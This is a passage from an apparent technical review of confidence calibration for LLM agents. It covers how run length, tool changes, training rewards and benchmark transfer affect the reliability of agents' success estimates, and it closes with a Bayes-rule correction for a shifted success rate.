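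They also grouped the SWE-bench Lite tasks by how many separate places the correct fix changes, which is a property of the task. The same agent solved 65.3% of tasks with one place to change and 37.8% of those with three. This 27-point drop is about half the drop between short and long runs, which suggests that much of that difference comes from the agent's behavior. The comparison is rough because the two groupings divide the tasks differently and the group with three places is small. On DeepPlanning, a set of shopping and travel planning tasks, success did not fall steadily as the number of requirements rose, because the mix of shopping and travel tasks also changed.

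Whether longer runs succeed more or less often than shorter ones can depend on the benchmark. Fan and colleagues report step counts separately for successful and failed runs. Calculated from those counts, the success rate on GAIA was about 12% for runs of eight steps or more and about 40% for shorter runs. On BFCL, it was about 65% for runs of 16 steps or more and about 37% for shorter runs. The researchers attribute the BFCL pattern to a rule that ends a round as soon as the model writes anything other than a function call, so an agent that goes wrong often stops early. A monitor that learned on GAIA to lower its estimates for long runs would lower them on BFCL for the runs more likely to succeed.

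The number of steps taken so far can still be a useful warning within one familiar environment, but it doesn't measure how much work the task needs.

### Judging long work

Longer runs also seem harder to judge. Fan and colleagues asked 20 language models to label the steps in the study's 1,000 runs and compared their labels with human labels. On the longest quarter of the runs in each set, the models' accuracy was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower. Their accuracy at finding the first mistake fell more, by 10.8 to 21.7 points. The strongest models generally lost less accuracy than the small open-weight ones.

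Something other than length may explain some of this loss. The researchers examined the errors of the strongest closed model and the strongest open-weight model in detail, and both tended to label steps as correct too often. Failed runs contain more wrong steps, and they were longer than successful ones in every set except BFCL. A lenient judge would therefore do worse on the long runs even if length did not affect how it judged each step. Separating the two effects would require comparing long and short runs with the same share of mistakes.

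A lenient judge becomes more overconfident as the success rate falls, even if its leniency stays the same. For example, a judge that approves every good run and half of the bad ones will approve 85% of runs when 70% succeed, which is 15 points too many. It will approve 60% when only 20% succeed, which is 40 points too many. If success falls on longer tasks, this judge's overconfidence will grow with task length.

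Research projects that run for hours give agents more ways to misjudge their progress. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five machine learning papers from 2025 conferences, removed each paper's method and asked agents to invent one that would beat the remaining baselines. An agent built on GPT-5, given 12 hours and $10 per attempt, beat the baseline in one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Results stopped improving after about nine hours, and giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not help.

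Garikaparthi and colleagues identified overconfidence in weak hypotheses as one of the repeated failures in the records of these runs. This is their interpretation of what the agents did, so it doesn't measure how many points too high an agent's estimates were. On one of the five tasks, they examined more than 20 runs and found that every proposed method followed the same template under a different name.

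Some of the misjudgments were about plain facts. In one run, the agent started a training job and checked on it for more than 55 messages. The job had stalled, so the log showed the same line every time, but the agent carried on as if the job were running. In another run, the agent started three training jobs, saw empty logs, decided the jobs had failed and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. The first agent was too optimistic about its experiment, and the second may have been too pessimistic. An agent has little chance to make either mistake on a short coding problem, where the tests finish in seconds.

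## When the agent's tools change

After checking an agent's confidence, an operator may add a tool, remove one or switch to another supplier's version. Even on the same tasks, this can change both the agent's success rate and its confidence, and not always together. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that evidence-gathering tools, such as web search, make an agent more overconfident, while tools that check its work, such as a code interpreter, make it less overconfident.

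### Confidence on wrong answers

Xuan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, in three setups. In the first it had no tools, and in the second they told it in the prompt that it could call one. In the third, they had also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, to train it to call the tool. The tool was a search engine for two sets of factual questions (Natural Questions and HotpotQA) and a Python interpreter for three sets of competition mathematics (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500).

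Xuan and colleagues compared the model's mean confidence on its wrong answers across all three setups. This figure is not a calibration error, because it leaves out the right answers. Subtracting accuracy from it gives a rough estimate of overconfidence, which is accurate if the model is about equally sure of its right and wrong answers. For the trained agents, whose ECE they also measured, the estimate is within about 0.03 of ECE on every question set.

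Each cell in the middle three columns gives the values without a tool, with a tool and a prompt, and after training.

| Questions (tool) | Accuracy (%) | Confidence on wrong answers | Estimated overconfidence | ECE after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 15.5, 34.3, 43.1 | 0.88, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.72, 0.56, 0.52 | 0.528 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 18.7, 22.4, 27.4 | 0.86, 0.91, 0.97 | 0.67, 0.69, 0.69 | 0.699 |
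| AIME 2024 (code) | 12.2, 4.4, 18.2 | 0.97, 0.92, 0.87 | 0.85, 0.87, 0.69 | 0.692 |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 15.7, 5.8, 19.8 | 0.97, 0.90, 0.88 | 0.81, 0.85, 0.68 | 0.687 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 63.4, 48.6, 77.0 | 0.97, 0.91, 0.89 | 0.34, 0.43, 0.12 | 0.151 |

Xuan and colleagues report that confidence on wrong answers rose with search and fell with code. The difference between no tool and a trained agent was statistically significant. Overall overconfidence, however, probably fell on Natural Questions when the model got a search engine, because accuracy rose by 28 points and confidence on wrong answers by only 7. On HotpotQA, overall overconfidence hardly changed. The model was severely overconfident before it could search.

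Running code helped the model only after training. Before training, giving it the option to run Python lowered the share of problems it solved by 8 to 15 points. Its confidence fell by less, so its estimated overconfidence rose. Adding a checking tool can therefore make calibration worse if the agent uses it badly.

### Noisy text and error messages

Xuan and colleagues explain the contrast by the feedback each tool gives. Python returns a syntax error or an exception when something is wrong, which gives the agent a reason to doubt itself. A search engine nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The agent may treat text that shares words with the question as support for its answer, and treat having searched as a sign that it has been careful. This fits an earlier finding in *SMARTCAL* (2024) that models tended to state the same confidence, such as 80%, whenever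 they had used the search tool.

Their experiment cannot confirm the explanation, because each tool came with its own kind of question. Search agents answered factual questions and code agents solved mathematics problems, so any difference between the tools could be due to the questions. Even without tools, the model's confidence on wrong answers was 0.97 in mathematics, where it could hardly rise, and 0.86 to 0.88 on factual questions. The trained agents also differed in training method.

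A cleaner design would give both tools to the same model on the same questions, such as numerical questions it could answer by either looking up or calculating the result. It would also help to compare wrong answers that followed an error message with those that followed a clean run. If the explanation is right, the agent should be less confident only in the first group.

Xuan and colleagues count SQL, the standard database query language, among the checking tools, so database queries are a useful test. In *Closing the Reflection Gap* (Zhu, 2026), agents wrote a query, saw the result or the error message, and then judged whether their answer was correct. Judging from averages over five benchmarks, an agent built on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct approved about 88% of its answers when 69% were right. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised these figures to about 93% and 75%, which left a gap of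 18 points. Zhu emphasizes the opposite mistake, since many of the answers the agent rejected were right, but the agent rejected few answers.

A query can run without errors and still return the wrong rows, so deterministic feedback doesn't guarantee good calibration. These agents might have been even more overconfident without seeing the results. Zhu compared training methods, not agents with and without a database.

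### A reward with a margin

To reduce overconfidence, Xuan and colleagues changed what the agent earns during training. The agent reasons, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, answers, and states a confidence q between 0 and 100%. It loses some reward if any of these parts is missing or out of order. The rest of its reward depends on the answer and on q, written as a fraction:

right answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)

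wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

The constants β₁ and β₂ are positive. If both are 1, a right answer earns from 1 at zero confidence to 2 at full confidence, and a wrong answer earns from 0 to −1. Any right answer earns at least 1 more than any wrong one, but this margin is between rewards, not between confidence levels.

The margin is meant to fix a problem with a simpler reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and subtracts the squared difference between confidence and outcome. Under that rule, an answer given with zero confidence earns 0 whether it is right or wrong, so an agent can avoid a penalty for a wrong answer by admitting that it doesn't know.

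The simpler rule gives an agent little reason to get better at questions it usually fails. Suppose the agent has a chance p of being right. Under both rules, with β₁ = β₂ = β, its expected reward is highest when it states a confidence of q = p. (If β₁ were twice β₂, an agent with a 50% chance would do best to state 67%.) An honest agent's expected reward is p² under the simpler rule and p + βp² under the rule with the margin. With β = 1, improving from a 10% to a 20% chance of success raises the expected reward by 0.03 under the simpler rule and by 0.13 under the rule with the margin.

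The results fit this. On Natural Questions, the simpler reward cut the 3-billion-parameter agent's ECE from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. With the margin, accuracy was 45.5% and ECE was 0.303. Temperature scaling of the original agent's confidence lowered ECE only to 0.500, but this is a weak comparison because the temperature was set to 1.5 in advance, not fitted. The rise in AUROC from 0.600 to 0.699 is better evidence that training did more than rescale the agent's confidence.

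The trained agent's Brier score on these questions was also 0.303. The two measures are equal when an agent states only 0% or 100% confidence, which suggests that this agent mostly did. If so, its accuracy and AUROC imply that about 65% of the answers it gave 100% were right, as were about a quarter of those it gave 0%.

### New questions and a new search engine

Xuan and colleagues then tested the agents on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions not used in training. The agents searched first with the Wikipedia copy and then with a commercial web search service. The standard agents below learned from a reward for correctness alone, and the others learned from the reward with the margin.

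| Agent | Search tool | Accuracy, standard agent | ECE, standard | ECE, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Wikipedia copy | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.192 |
| | Web service | 76.2% | 0.213 | 0.175 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wikipedia copy | 40.7% | 0.441 | 0.150 |
| | Web service | 70.3% | 0.204 | 0.176 |
| Qwen3-4B | Wikipedia copy | 42.2% | 0.287 | 0.106 |
| | Web service | 85.3% | 0.140 | 0.034 |

The better calibration carried over to new questions and to a new search engine, but with the web service the advantage was much smaller for two of the three agents. Discrimination didn't carry over as well. With the web service, the margin reward raised the smallest agent's AUROC from 0.659 to 0.823 but lowered it for the other two, from 0.831 to 0.790 and from 0.825 to 0.765.

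The standard 3-billion-parameter agent is perhaps the more instructive case for an operator. When the search engine changed, its accuracy rose by 41 points and its ECE fell by 0.40, without any new training. If it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 96% before the change and 97% after. A recalibration map fitted with the old search engine would have lowered mean confidence to about 35%, which would have been 41 points too low with the new engine.

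At least one of the agents trained with the margin, Qwen3-4B, did adjust its confidence when the tool changed. Judging by the agent's accuracy and ECE, its mean confidence was at most 53% with Wikipedia and at least 81% with the web service. Its confidence somehow reflected that the new tool worked better.

Xuan and colleagues also used the reward to train a code agent on mathematics, where ECE fell from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024 and from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500. This shows that the method works with a second tool, but because the code agent was trained separately, it doesn't show whether an agent trained with search stays calibrated when given a code interpreter. All the models had 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers don't know whether larger ones behave the same way.

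Rewarding agents for accurate self-assessment can also lead them to approve almost every answer. Zhu gave the SQL agents a small bonus whenever their verdict matched the outcome, and the share of rejected answers that were right fell from 44.4% to 7.7%. But the agents became less underconfident mainly by rejecting very few answers. The published averages imply that they now approved about 98% of their answers, with 76.5% of them right.

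### Five models on four sets of tools

When an agent moves to a new job, several of its tools usually change at once. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) applied confidence methods built for single answers to whole runs in four settings, each with its own tools. The settings were 200 multi-turn function-calling tasks from BFCL-v4 and the airline, retail and telecom customer-service tasks of τ²-bench. The models were gpt-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3.

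They compared three kinds of method. The first combines token probabilities over the agent's actions. The second asks the model to judge its own finished run. The third runs the same task three more times and measures how well the runs agree, for example on which tools the agent used, on the final message, or on the outcome as judged by a second model.

| Method | Extra cost per task | Mean of best AUROC | Highest AUROC |
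|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Model judges its own run | One call | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement on actions | Three more runs | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement on closing message | Three more runs, plus comparisons | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement on outcome | Three more runs, plus three judge calls | 0.686 | 0.868 |

The means make some methods look better than they are, because Bouchard and Chauhan picked the best variant for each model and setting after seeing the results. The token-probability figure is the best of a dozen variants, while agreement on outcome has only one.

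No method distinguished successful runs from failed ones well in every setting. When the researchers asked each model whether its run had succeeded and used the probability of "true" as its confidence, AUROC averaged 0.79 on BFCL-v4 and 0.44 on the airline tasks, which is worse than chance. The airline set has only 50 tasks, so its figures are noisy. Counting the agent's turns and assuming that shorter runs are more likely to succeed gave an average of 0.71 on the airline tasks. Across the three customer-service settings, this method averaged 0.66, compared with 0.59 for the model's own verdict.

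Token probabilities were the least dependable measure of confidence, because their performance depended on how they were combined across turns. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging over turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, but using the first turn alone gave 0.23. An operator who chose between these methods in another setting might have trusted the runs most likely to fail.

Agreement between runs can mislead too, since an agent may fail in the same way every time. On the telecom tasks, gpt-4o-mini solved only 11%, and agreement on outcome had an AUROC of 0.34, where 0.5 is chance.

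Bouchard and Chauhan measured calibration only for the raw scores, without fitting a recalibration map. For stated confidence, ECE ranged from 0.05 to 0.56, and the direction of the error changed with the setting and the model. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 16% of retail tasks with an ECE of 0.56. Underconfidence can contribute no more than the success rate, 0.16, so most of that error was overconfidence. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 80% of telecom tasks with an ECE of 0.48. Overconfidence can contribute no more than the failure rate, 0.20, so at least 0.28 of that error was underconfidence.

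The settings differ in their customers, rules and difficulty as well as their tools, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the tools. A smaller experiment by Bouchard and Chauhan came closer to doing so. They had gpt-4o-mini call the same retail tools through the provider's built-in interface instead of writing its calls as text. Success was 40%, against 37% before, and the AUROC of agreement on outcome was 0.761, against 0.759. But the built-in interface didn't expose comparable token probabilities for the calls, so a monitor that relied on them would have lost its signal.

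### What to refit

None of these studies fitted a recalibration map to whole runs with one set of tools and then tested it with another, so the advice that follows is inference. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani et al., 2025) found that a confidence estimator built on a model's internal activations worked for software functions it had never seen. But the estimator predicts whether a single tool call is correct, and a run can fail even if every call is correct.

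When an operator replaces a tool with a better or worse one of the same type, the success rate is the first thing to remeasure. In the web search example, the odds of success rose sixfold while confidence probably stayed about the same, so most of the correction would come from refitting the constant in Platt scaling. About 100 labelled runs would be enough to estimate the new success rate to within 10 points. The slope may need refitting too, because AUROC also rose or fell by 0.04 to 0.06 for the three standard agents.

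Removing a search engine is probably more dangerous than adding one. Based on the Natural Questions figures, an agent that loses its search engine could become 19 to 28 points less accurate, while its confidence on wrong answers falls by only 2 to 7 points. The old calibration map would then give estimates that are far too high but do not look unusual.

Adding a tool can change what a given confidence means, so the agent needs a new calibration map rather than an adjusted constant. The agent may state 80% because it searched, or lose confidence after an error that it goes on to fix. If there are enough labelled runs, it makes sense to fit those that used the new tool separately from those that did not. Any rule for combining token probabilities, and any use of run length as a warning, should be selected again, because the relationship of either signal to success can reverse in a new setting.

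## A calibrator fitted on one benchmark and used on another

The advice on changed tools was inferred, because none of those studies fitted a calibrator in one setting and used it in another. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang et al., ICML 2026) tested this by fitting calibrators on each of eight benchmarks and applying them unchanged to the other seven. It also tested a single calibrator for all agents. Most of the calibrators ranked runs nearly as well on the new benchmark as on the old one, but their probabilities were often badly wrong.

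### From token probabilities to 48 numbers

The agent wrote its actions as Python code and could search the web. The method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, starts from the probabilities that the language model gave to the tokens it wrote at every step of the run. For each step, it computes the average token probability and several measures of how unevenly confidence is distributed over the tokens, such as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

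Runs have different numbers of steps, so the method then condenses these values into 48 features of the whole run, in four families.

| Family | Features | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | How confidence changes between steps | The largest drop from one step to the next |
| Position | 14 | The first and last steps | Average token probability in the last step |
| Stability | 10 | Averages and variation over all steps | How much the unevenness varies |
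| Structure | 5 | The size of the run | Number of steps, tokens per step |

If a three-step run has average token probabilities of 0.92, 0.78 and 0.88, the changes between steps are −0.14 and +0.10. The mean change is −0.02, the largest drop is 0.14, and the change from first step to last is −0.04. All of these are features in the dynamics family.

The last stage is a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and outputs a probability:

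P(success) = σ(w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₄₈φ₄₈ + b),

where the φs are the features, the ws their weights and b a constant. A penalty on large weights stops the regression from fitting accidents in a few hundred runs. The full version of the calibrator keeps all 48 features. The reduced version uses a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, which left between 5 and 23 features on average, depending on the benchmark.

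The features are less varied than their names suggest. Four of the 48 duplicate others, according to the published formulas, and the entropy features mostly measure how much the agent wrote. The entropy of a step is −Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ, where πᵢ is token i's share of the step's total confidence. If all n tokens have the same confidence, the entropy is ln n. If half have a probability of 1 and half have 0.5, it is only 0.06 lower, whereas making the step ten times as long raises it by 2.3. Zhang and colleagues fitted the reduced calibrator five times on each benchmark, and in at least 15 of the 40 fits the feature with the largest weight was an entropy or a token count. How much an agent typically writes could easily differ between benchmarks for reasons unrelated to success.

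### Fitting and testing on the same benchmark

Seven of the eight benchmarks supplied about 500 runs each: SimpleQA, HotpotQA, MATH500, Humanity's Last Exam (the hardest), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions with unstated reasoning steps), GPQA (graduate-level science questions, here without their multiple-choice options) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). The eighth, GAIA, has 165 tasks that often need several tools. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the final answers and agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time.

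Zhang and colleagues fitted their calibrators on four fifths of each benchmark's runs and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth was held out. With a GPT-4.1 agent, the reduced calibrator's ECE ranged from 0.031 on Humanity's Last Exam to 0.142 on GAIA, and its AUROC ranged from 0.644 to 0.816. On Humanity's Last Exam, the raw token probabilities had an ECE of 0.686, and temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.436.

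Temperature scaling is a weak baseline there. The Brier scores imply that the agent solved only about 10% of the questions, and no temperature can lower a confidence above 0.5 to below 0.5, so temperature scaling could not have brought the ECE below about 0.40. Platt scaling could have brought it close to zero. Most of the improvement from 0.436 to 0.031 may therefore come from the constant b in the regression. The modest AUROC of 0.644 is a better guide to what the 48 features contributed.

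One of the paper's illustrations has the same weakness. Asked for the frequency of the last note of a German folk song under a special tuning, the agent gave a wrong answer with 97% confidence in its last step, and the calibrator lowered this to 5%. But a calibrator fitted on a benchmark with a 10% success rate gives low confidence to nearly every run.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse the calibrator can do on new runs than on the runs used to fit it. The bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of fitting runs. It assumes the new runs come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover runs from another benchmark.

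Mammen and colleagues refitted the method for three small coding models on Bash, SQL and Python tasks in which the agent acts on an environment for at most ten turns. AUROC ranged from 0.575 to 0.800 and ECE from 0.020 to 0.107. The Brier score was better than that from always giving the base rate as the confidence in eight of the nine combinations of model and language. The exception was a 7-billion-parameter model on Bash, which had only 200 tasks.

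*Confidence Comes from Experience* reported worse results. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the calibrator's ECE was 0.04 to 0.22, and for three of the four models it was higher than the ECE of the model's own stated confidence. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, the calibrator's ECE reached 0.285. However, the study used an adapted version of the calibrator, and one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, doesn't expose the token probabilities that the original needs, so these figures are weak evidence against the original method.

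### Six transfers

In the main transfer test, Zhang and colleagues fitted calibrators on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro and used them on other benchmarks without refitting. The table gives the results for the reduced version. In each cell, the first number is for a calibrator fitted on the target benchmark and the second is for the transferred one.

| Fitted on | Used on | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
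| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.082, 0.070 | 0.183, 0.183 | 0.729, 0.732 |
| | StrategyQA | 0.055, 0.064 | 0.136, 0.135 | 0.665, 0.681 |
| | GPQA | 0.102, 0.304 | 0.213, 0.330 | 0.706, 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.048, 0.081 | 0.070, 0.083 | 0.816, 0.792 |
| | StrategyQA | 0.055, 0.028 | 0.136, 0.131 | 0.665, 0.689 |
| | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.031, 0.504 | 0.090, 0.349 | 0.644, 0.645 |

Four of the six transfers worked about as well as fitting on the target. From SimpleQA to HotpotQA, for example, nothing was lost.

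The calibrator fitted on SimpleQA had worse calibration and discrimination when used on GPQA. Its ECE was 0.304 for the reduced version and 0.435 for the full one, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 for calibrators fitted on GPQA. AUROC fell from about 0.70 to 0.63 and 0.59, respectively.

A calibrator fitted on MMLU-Pro had an ECE of 0.46 to 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam, against 0.03 to 0.07 for calibrators fitted on that benchmark. Its probabilities were about 50 percentage points too high. AUROC stayed the same in both versions, so the calibrator was no worse than one fitted there at telling which answers were more likely to be right.

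Subtracting the same amount from every confidence lowers the Brier score by at most the square of the mean error, and the mean error is never larger than the ECE. On Humanity's Last Exam, subtracting the squared ECE gives 0.349 − 0.504² = 0.095 at best, close to the 0.090 of a calibrator fitted there. Nearly all the extra loss came from a uniform shift, which an operator could undo by correcting for the new success rate. On GPQA, the same calculation gives 0.330 − 0.304² = 0.238 at best, well short of the 0.213 of a calibrator fitted there and only slightly better than the 0.250 from stating 50% every time. Even after the correction, the transferred calibrator would hardly be worth using on GPQA.

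### Similar tasks or similar success rates

Zhang and colleagues attribute the results to how similar the tasks are. SimpleQA and HotpotQA lie close together in a plot of their features, and GPQA lies apart. Humanity's Last Exam lies near MMLU-Pro in the plot, and they attribute the failure there to a difference in reasoning, since the agent chooses among given answers on MMLU-Pro but not on the exam. The success on StrategyQA would then come from a similar answer format, since both benchmarks have short, fixed answers.

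The published results for every pair of benchmarks allow a check on these explanations, and the one based on answer format does not hold up well. The MMLU-Pro calibrator was fitted on multiple-choice questions, but on SimpleQA, where the agent writes its own answers, it had an ECE of 0.054, lower than the 0.068 of SimpleQA's own calibrator. And a calibrator fitted on MATH500, where the agent also writes its own answers, was still poorly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, with an ECE of 0.40.

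Differences in success rate explain more of the transfer error. The Brier scores and transfer errors imply that the GPT-4.1 agent solved about 10% of Humanity's Last Exam, about 40% of GPQA, and between 70% and 90% of HotpotQA, SimpleQA, StrategyQA, MMLU-Pro and MATH500. Of the 56 transfers with the reduced calibrator, 12 had an ECE of 0.10 or less, and all 12 were among those five easier benchmarks. The average ECE was 0.11 for transfers among the five, 0.26 from one of the five to a harder benchmark, and 0.39 from a harder benchmark to one of the five, where the calibrator was mostly too pessimistic.

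Across all 56 transfers, ECE averaged 0.24, compared with 0.07 for calibrators fitted on the target benchmark. Average AUROC fell much less, from 0.72 to 0.66. An ECE more than three times as large is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' description of calibration across domains as stable.

The strongest evidence for success rates comes from repeating all the transfers with GPT-4o as the agent's model. The next table shows the ECE of the reduced calibrator when it was fitted on SimpleQA and used on each of the other benchmarks.

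| Agent's model | Humanity's Last Exam | GPQA | GAIA | HotpotQA | StrategyQA | MMLU-Pro | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The pattern is almost exactly reversed. Both rows use the same questions, so subject matter and answer format cannot be the reason. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o solved far fewer SimpleQA questions than GPT-4.1. A calibrator fitted on GPT-4o's runs would then have learned to predict failure, which suits hard benchmarks but is much too pessimistic on easy ones.

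Success rates don't fully explain the calibration error either. The calibrator fitted on HotpotQA, where the GPT-4.1 agent succeeded about 70% of the time, had an ECE of only 0.13 on Humanity's Last Exam. The features it used, fewer than eight on average, must have changed enough on the harder questions to lower its estimates. The MMLU-Pro calibrator's estimates also fell, from an average of roughly 85% on its own benchmark to roughly 60% on the exam, but they needed to fall to about 10%. Calibrators of this kind do lower their estimates on harder questions, by an amount that depends on the features they select.

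The loss of discrimination on GPQA fits the original explanation better. All seven calibrators fitted on other benchmarks had an AUROC below 0.63 on GPQA, against 0.706 for the one fitted on GPQA itself. That was true even of the HotpotQA calibrator, whose ECE there (0.108) was nearly as good as that of the GPQA calibrator. Zhang and colleagues found that the useful features were concentrated in the first and last steps on GPQA but spread over several families on SimpleQA. If different signals predict success on the two benchmarks, weights learned on one will rank runs poorly on the other, and correcting for the success rate won't fix the ranking.

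### One calibrator for every agent

An operator facing an unfamiliar environment cannot know in advance which benchmark would be best for fitting a calibrator. Zhang and colleagues therefore pooled 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks and fitted a single calibrator on them, which they call the General Agent Calibrator. They tested it on GAIA, which they had left out of the pool.

| Calibrator | ECE on GAIA | Brier score | AUROC |
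|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the last step | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
| Transferred from knowledge questions | 0.255 | 0.273 | 0.620 |
| Transferred from reasoning questions | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.619 |
| Fitted on GAIA, all features | 0.169 | 0.265 | 0.620 |
| Fitted on GAIA, reduced | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |
| Pooled, all features | 0.128 | 0.250 | 0.636 |
| Pooled, reduced | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |

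The pooled calibrator had the lowest ECE, lower even than a calibrator fitted on GAIA itself. Zhang and colleagues emphasize this result and suggest that the calibrator could become a universal reliability layer for AI agents.

The evidence for that is weak, because the difference between 0.118 and 0.142 is smaller than the noise expected from 165 tasks. Even a perfect calibrator would have a measured ECE of about 0.1 by chance if its predictions filled ten groups evenly, with about 16 runs in each. The published margins of error, such as ±0.006 for the pooled calibrator, come from repeated fits tested on the same tasks, so they don't include this noise.

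The reduced calibrator fitted on GAIA also had a better Brier score and AUROC than the pooled one, even though it was fitted on about 132 runs in each rotation, compared with 3,446 for the pooled one. It would probably improve with more runs.

A Brier score of 0.245 is also barely better than the 0.250 from always stating 50%, which would probably have had a low ECE too. If the calibrator fitted on GAIA did at least as well as stating GAIA's success rate on every task, that rate was between 37% and 63%, and always stating 50% would have had an ECE of at most 0.13. The pooled calibrator does rank runs better than a constant, but an ECE of 0.118 is not impressive on a benchmark like this.

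It is also unclear whether the variety of the pooled data mattered. The full calibrator fitted on MMLU-Pro alone had an ECE of 0.126, a Brier score of 0.249 and an AUROC of 0.650 on GAIA, practically the same as the pooled version with all features. But the full calibrator fitted on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.42, and nobody could have known beforehand that MMLU-Pro was the better choice. Pooling at least avoids having to guess which benchmark to fit on.

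Zhang and colleagues tested the pooled calibrator on unused runs from the same seven benchmarks. Its AUROC was 0.843, higher than the reduced calibrator had reached on any single benchmark. A calibrator fitted on mixed data can score well by recognizing which benchmark a run came from, because runs from MATH500 usually succeed and runs from Humanity's Last Exam usually fail. The five structure features alone, which only count steps and tokens, had an AUROC of 0.783. Recognizing the benchmark is useful if a new environment resembles one in the pool. It could mislead where length relates differently to success, as on the function-calling benchmark BFCL, where longer runs were more likely to succeed.

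All seven pooled benchmarks, six question sets and the MATH500 mathematics problems, require a short answer. The agent could search and run code, but none of the seven requires it to change anything outside its own conversation, such as a repository, a database or a customer's booking. GAIA, the eighth benchmark, is the only one whose tasks often need long planning and several tools, but they too end in an answer that a judge compares with the correct one. The experiment therefore supports a claim about agents that answer questions, but provides little evidence about agents that repair software or fill in forms.

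### Longer runs and new agents

Zhang and colleagues didn't test a calibrator on tasks longer than those used to fit it. In their compute estimates, they treat a 2,000-token run as long. In the coding runs that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, most agents had used 20,000 tokens before making their first edit.

Some of the 48 features would probably transfer badly to runs of very different length. One is the number of steps divided by ten, which the regression multiplies by a fixed weight. This feature is 1 for a ten-step run and 20 for a 200-step run, so any small effect it had in fitting becomes 20 times as large. The largest drop in confidence between two steps also tends to be bigger in a longer run, because there are more steps where a big drop can occur. Averages over steps have the opposite problem, since they ignore the length of the run.

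The closest test on longer runs used web agents, which operate websites through a browser. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to unfinished runs, to estimate at each step whether the agent has already made the mistake that will cause the task to fail. One of the runs they describe reached a limit of 30 steps. They fitted the method on four categories of website, such as shopping and travel, and tested it on a fifth, holding out each of the five in turn. The mean Brier score across the held-out categories was 0.204.

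Their own method, which needs no token probabilities, scored 0.191. It counts things like repeated clicks and page errors, and asks the agent the same question ten times to see whether its answers agree. Fitting it on a different category instead of the same one made its Brier score only 0.003 worse. A new category is a mild change, though, because the agents and the browser actions stay the same and only the websites and goals differ.

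Zhang and colleagues also did not apply an existing calibrator to a new agent. They tried the method with six language models on SimpleQA and with a second, more elaborate agent framework on GPQA, and it improved calibration every time. These results show that one can fit a calibrator for many agents, but they don't test whether a calibrator fitted for one agent works for another. The reversal between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o gives some reason to doubt that it does, because the two calibrators learned to predict very different success rates from the same benchmark.

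A study of another predictor suggests that a new agent may only sometimes cause large calibration errors. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examined a program that reads the start of a coding run and predicts success or failure. Cao fitted it on runs from some of ten models on SWE-bench Verified, then used it unchanged on models not used in the fitting. For most pairs of these new models, the calibration errors were similar. But even after a correction for each model's own success rate, predictions of success were about 14 points too high for GPT-5 mini, and predictions of failure were about 11 points too high for Claude Opus 4.6. Checking the predictor on a few other models would not have revealed either error.

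## Correcting for a different success rate

The main error in the calibrator transferred to Humanity's Last Exam was the success rate, which an operator can correct. The calibrator transferred to GPQA also ranked runs less accurately, which this correction cannot fix. The correction uses Bayes' rule and is exact when the new environment brings only a prior shift and the calibrator was accurate in the old environment.

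### One multiplication

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. After a monitor sees a signal from a run, such as a confidence score,

odds of success given the signal = base-rate odds × (P(signal | success) / P(signal | failure)).

In a prior shift, successes still produce each signal as often as before, and so do failures. The last factor is therefore the same in both environments, and dividing one environment's equation by the other's removes it:

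new odds = old odds × (target base-rate odds / source base-rate odds).

Suppose a calibrator was fitted in an environment where 70% of runs succeed. It gives an 80% chance of success to a run in a new environment, where only 25% succeed. The base-rate odds fall from 7/3 to 1/3, a factor of seven. Dividing the run's original odds of 4 to 1 by seven gives 4/7, or a corrected probability of about 36%.

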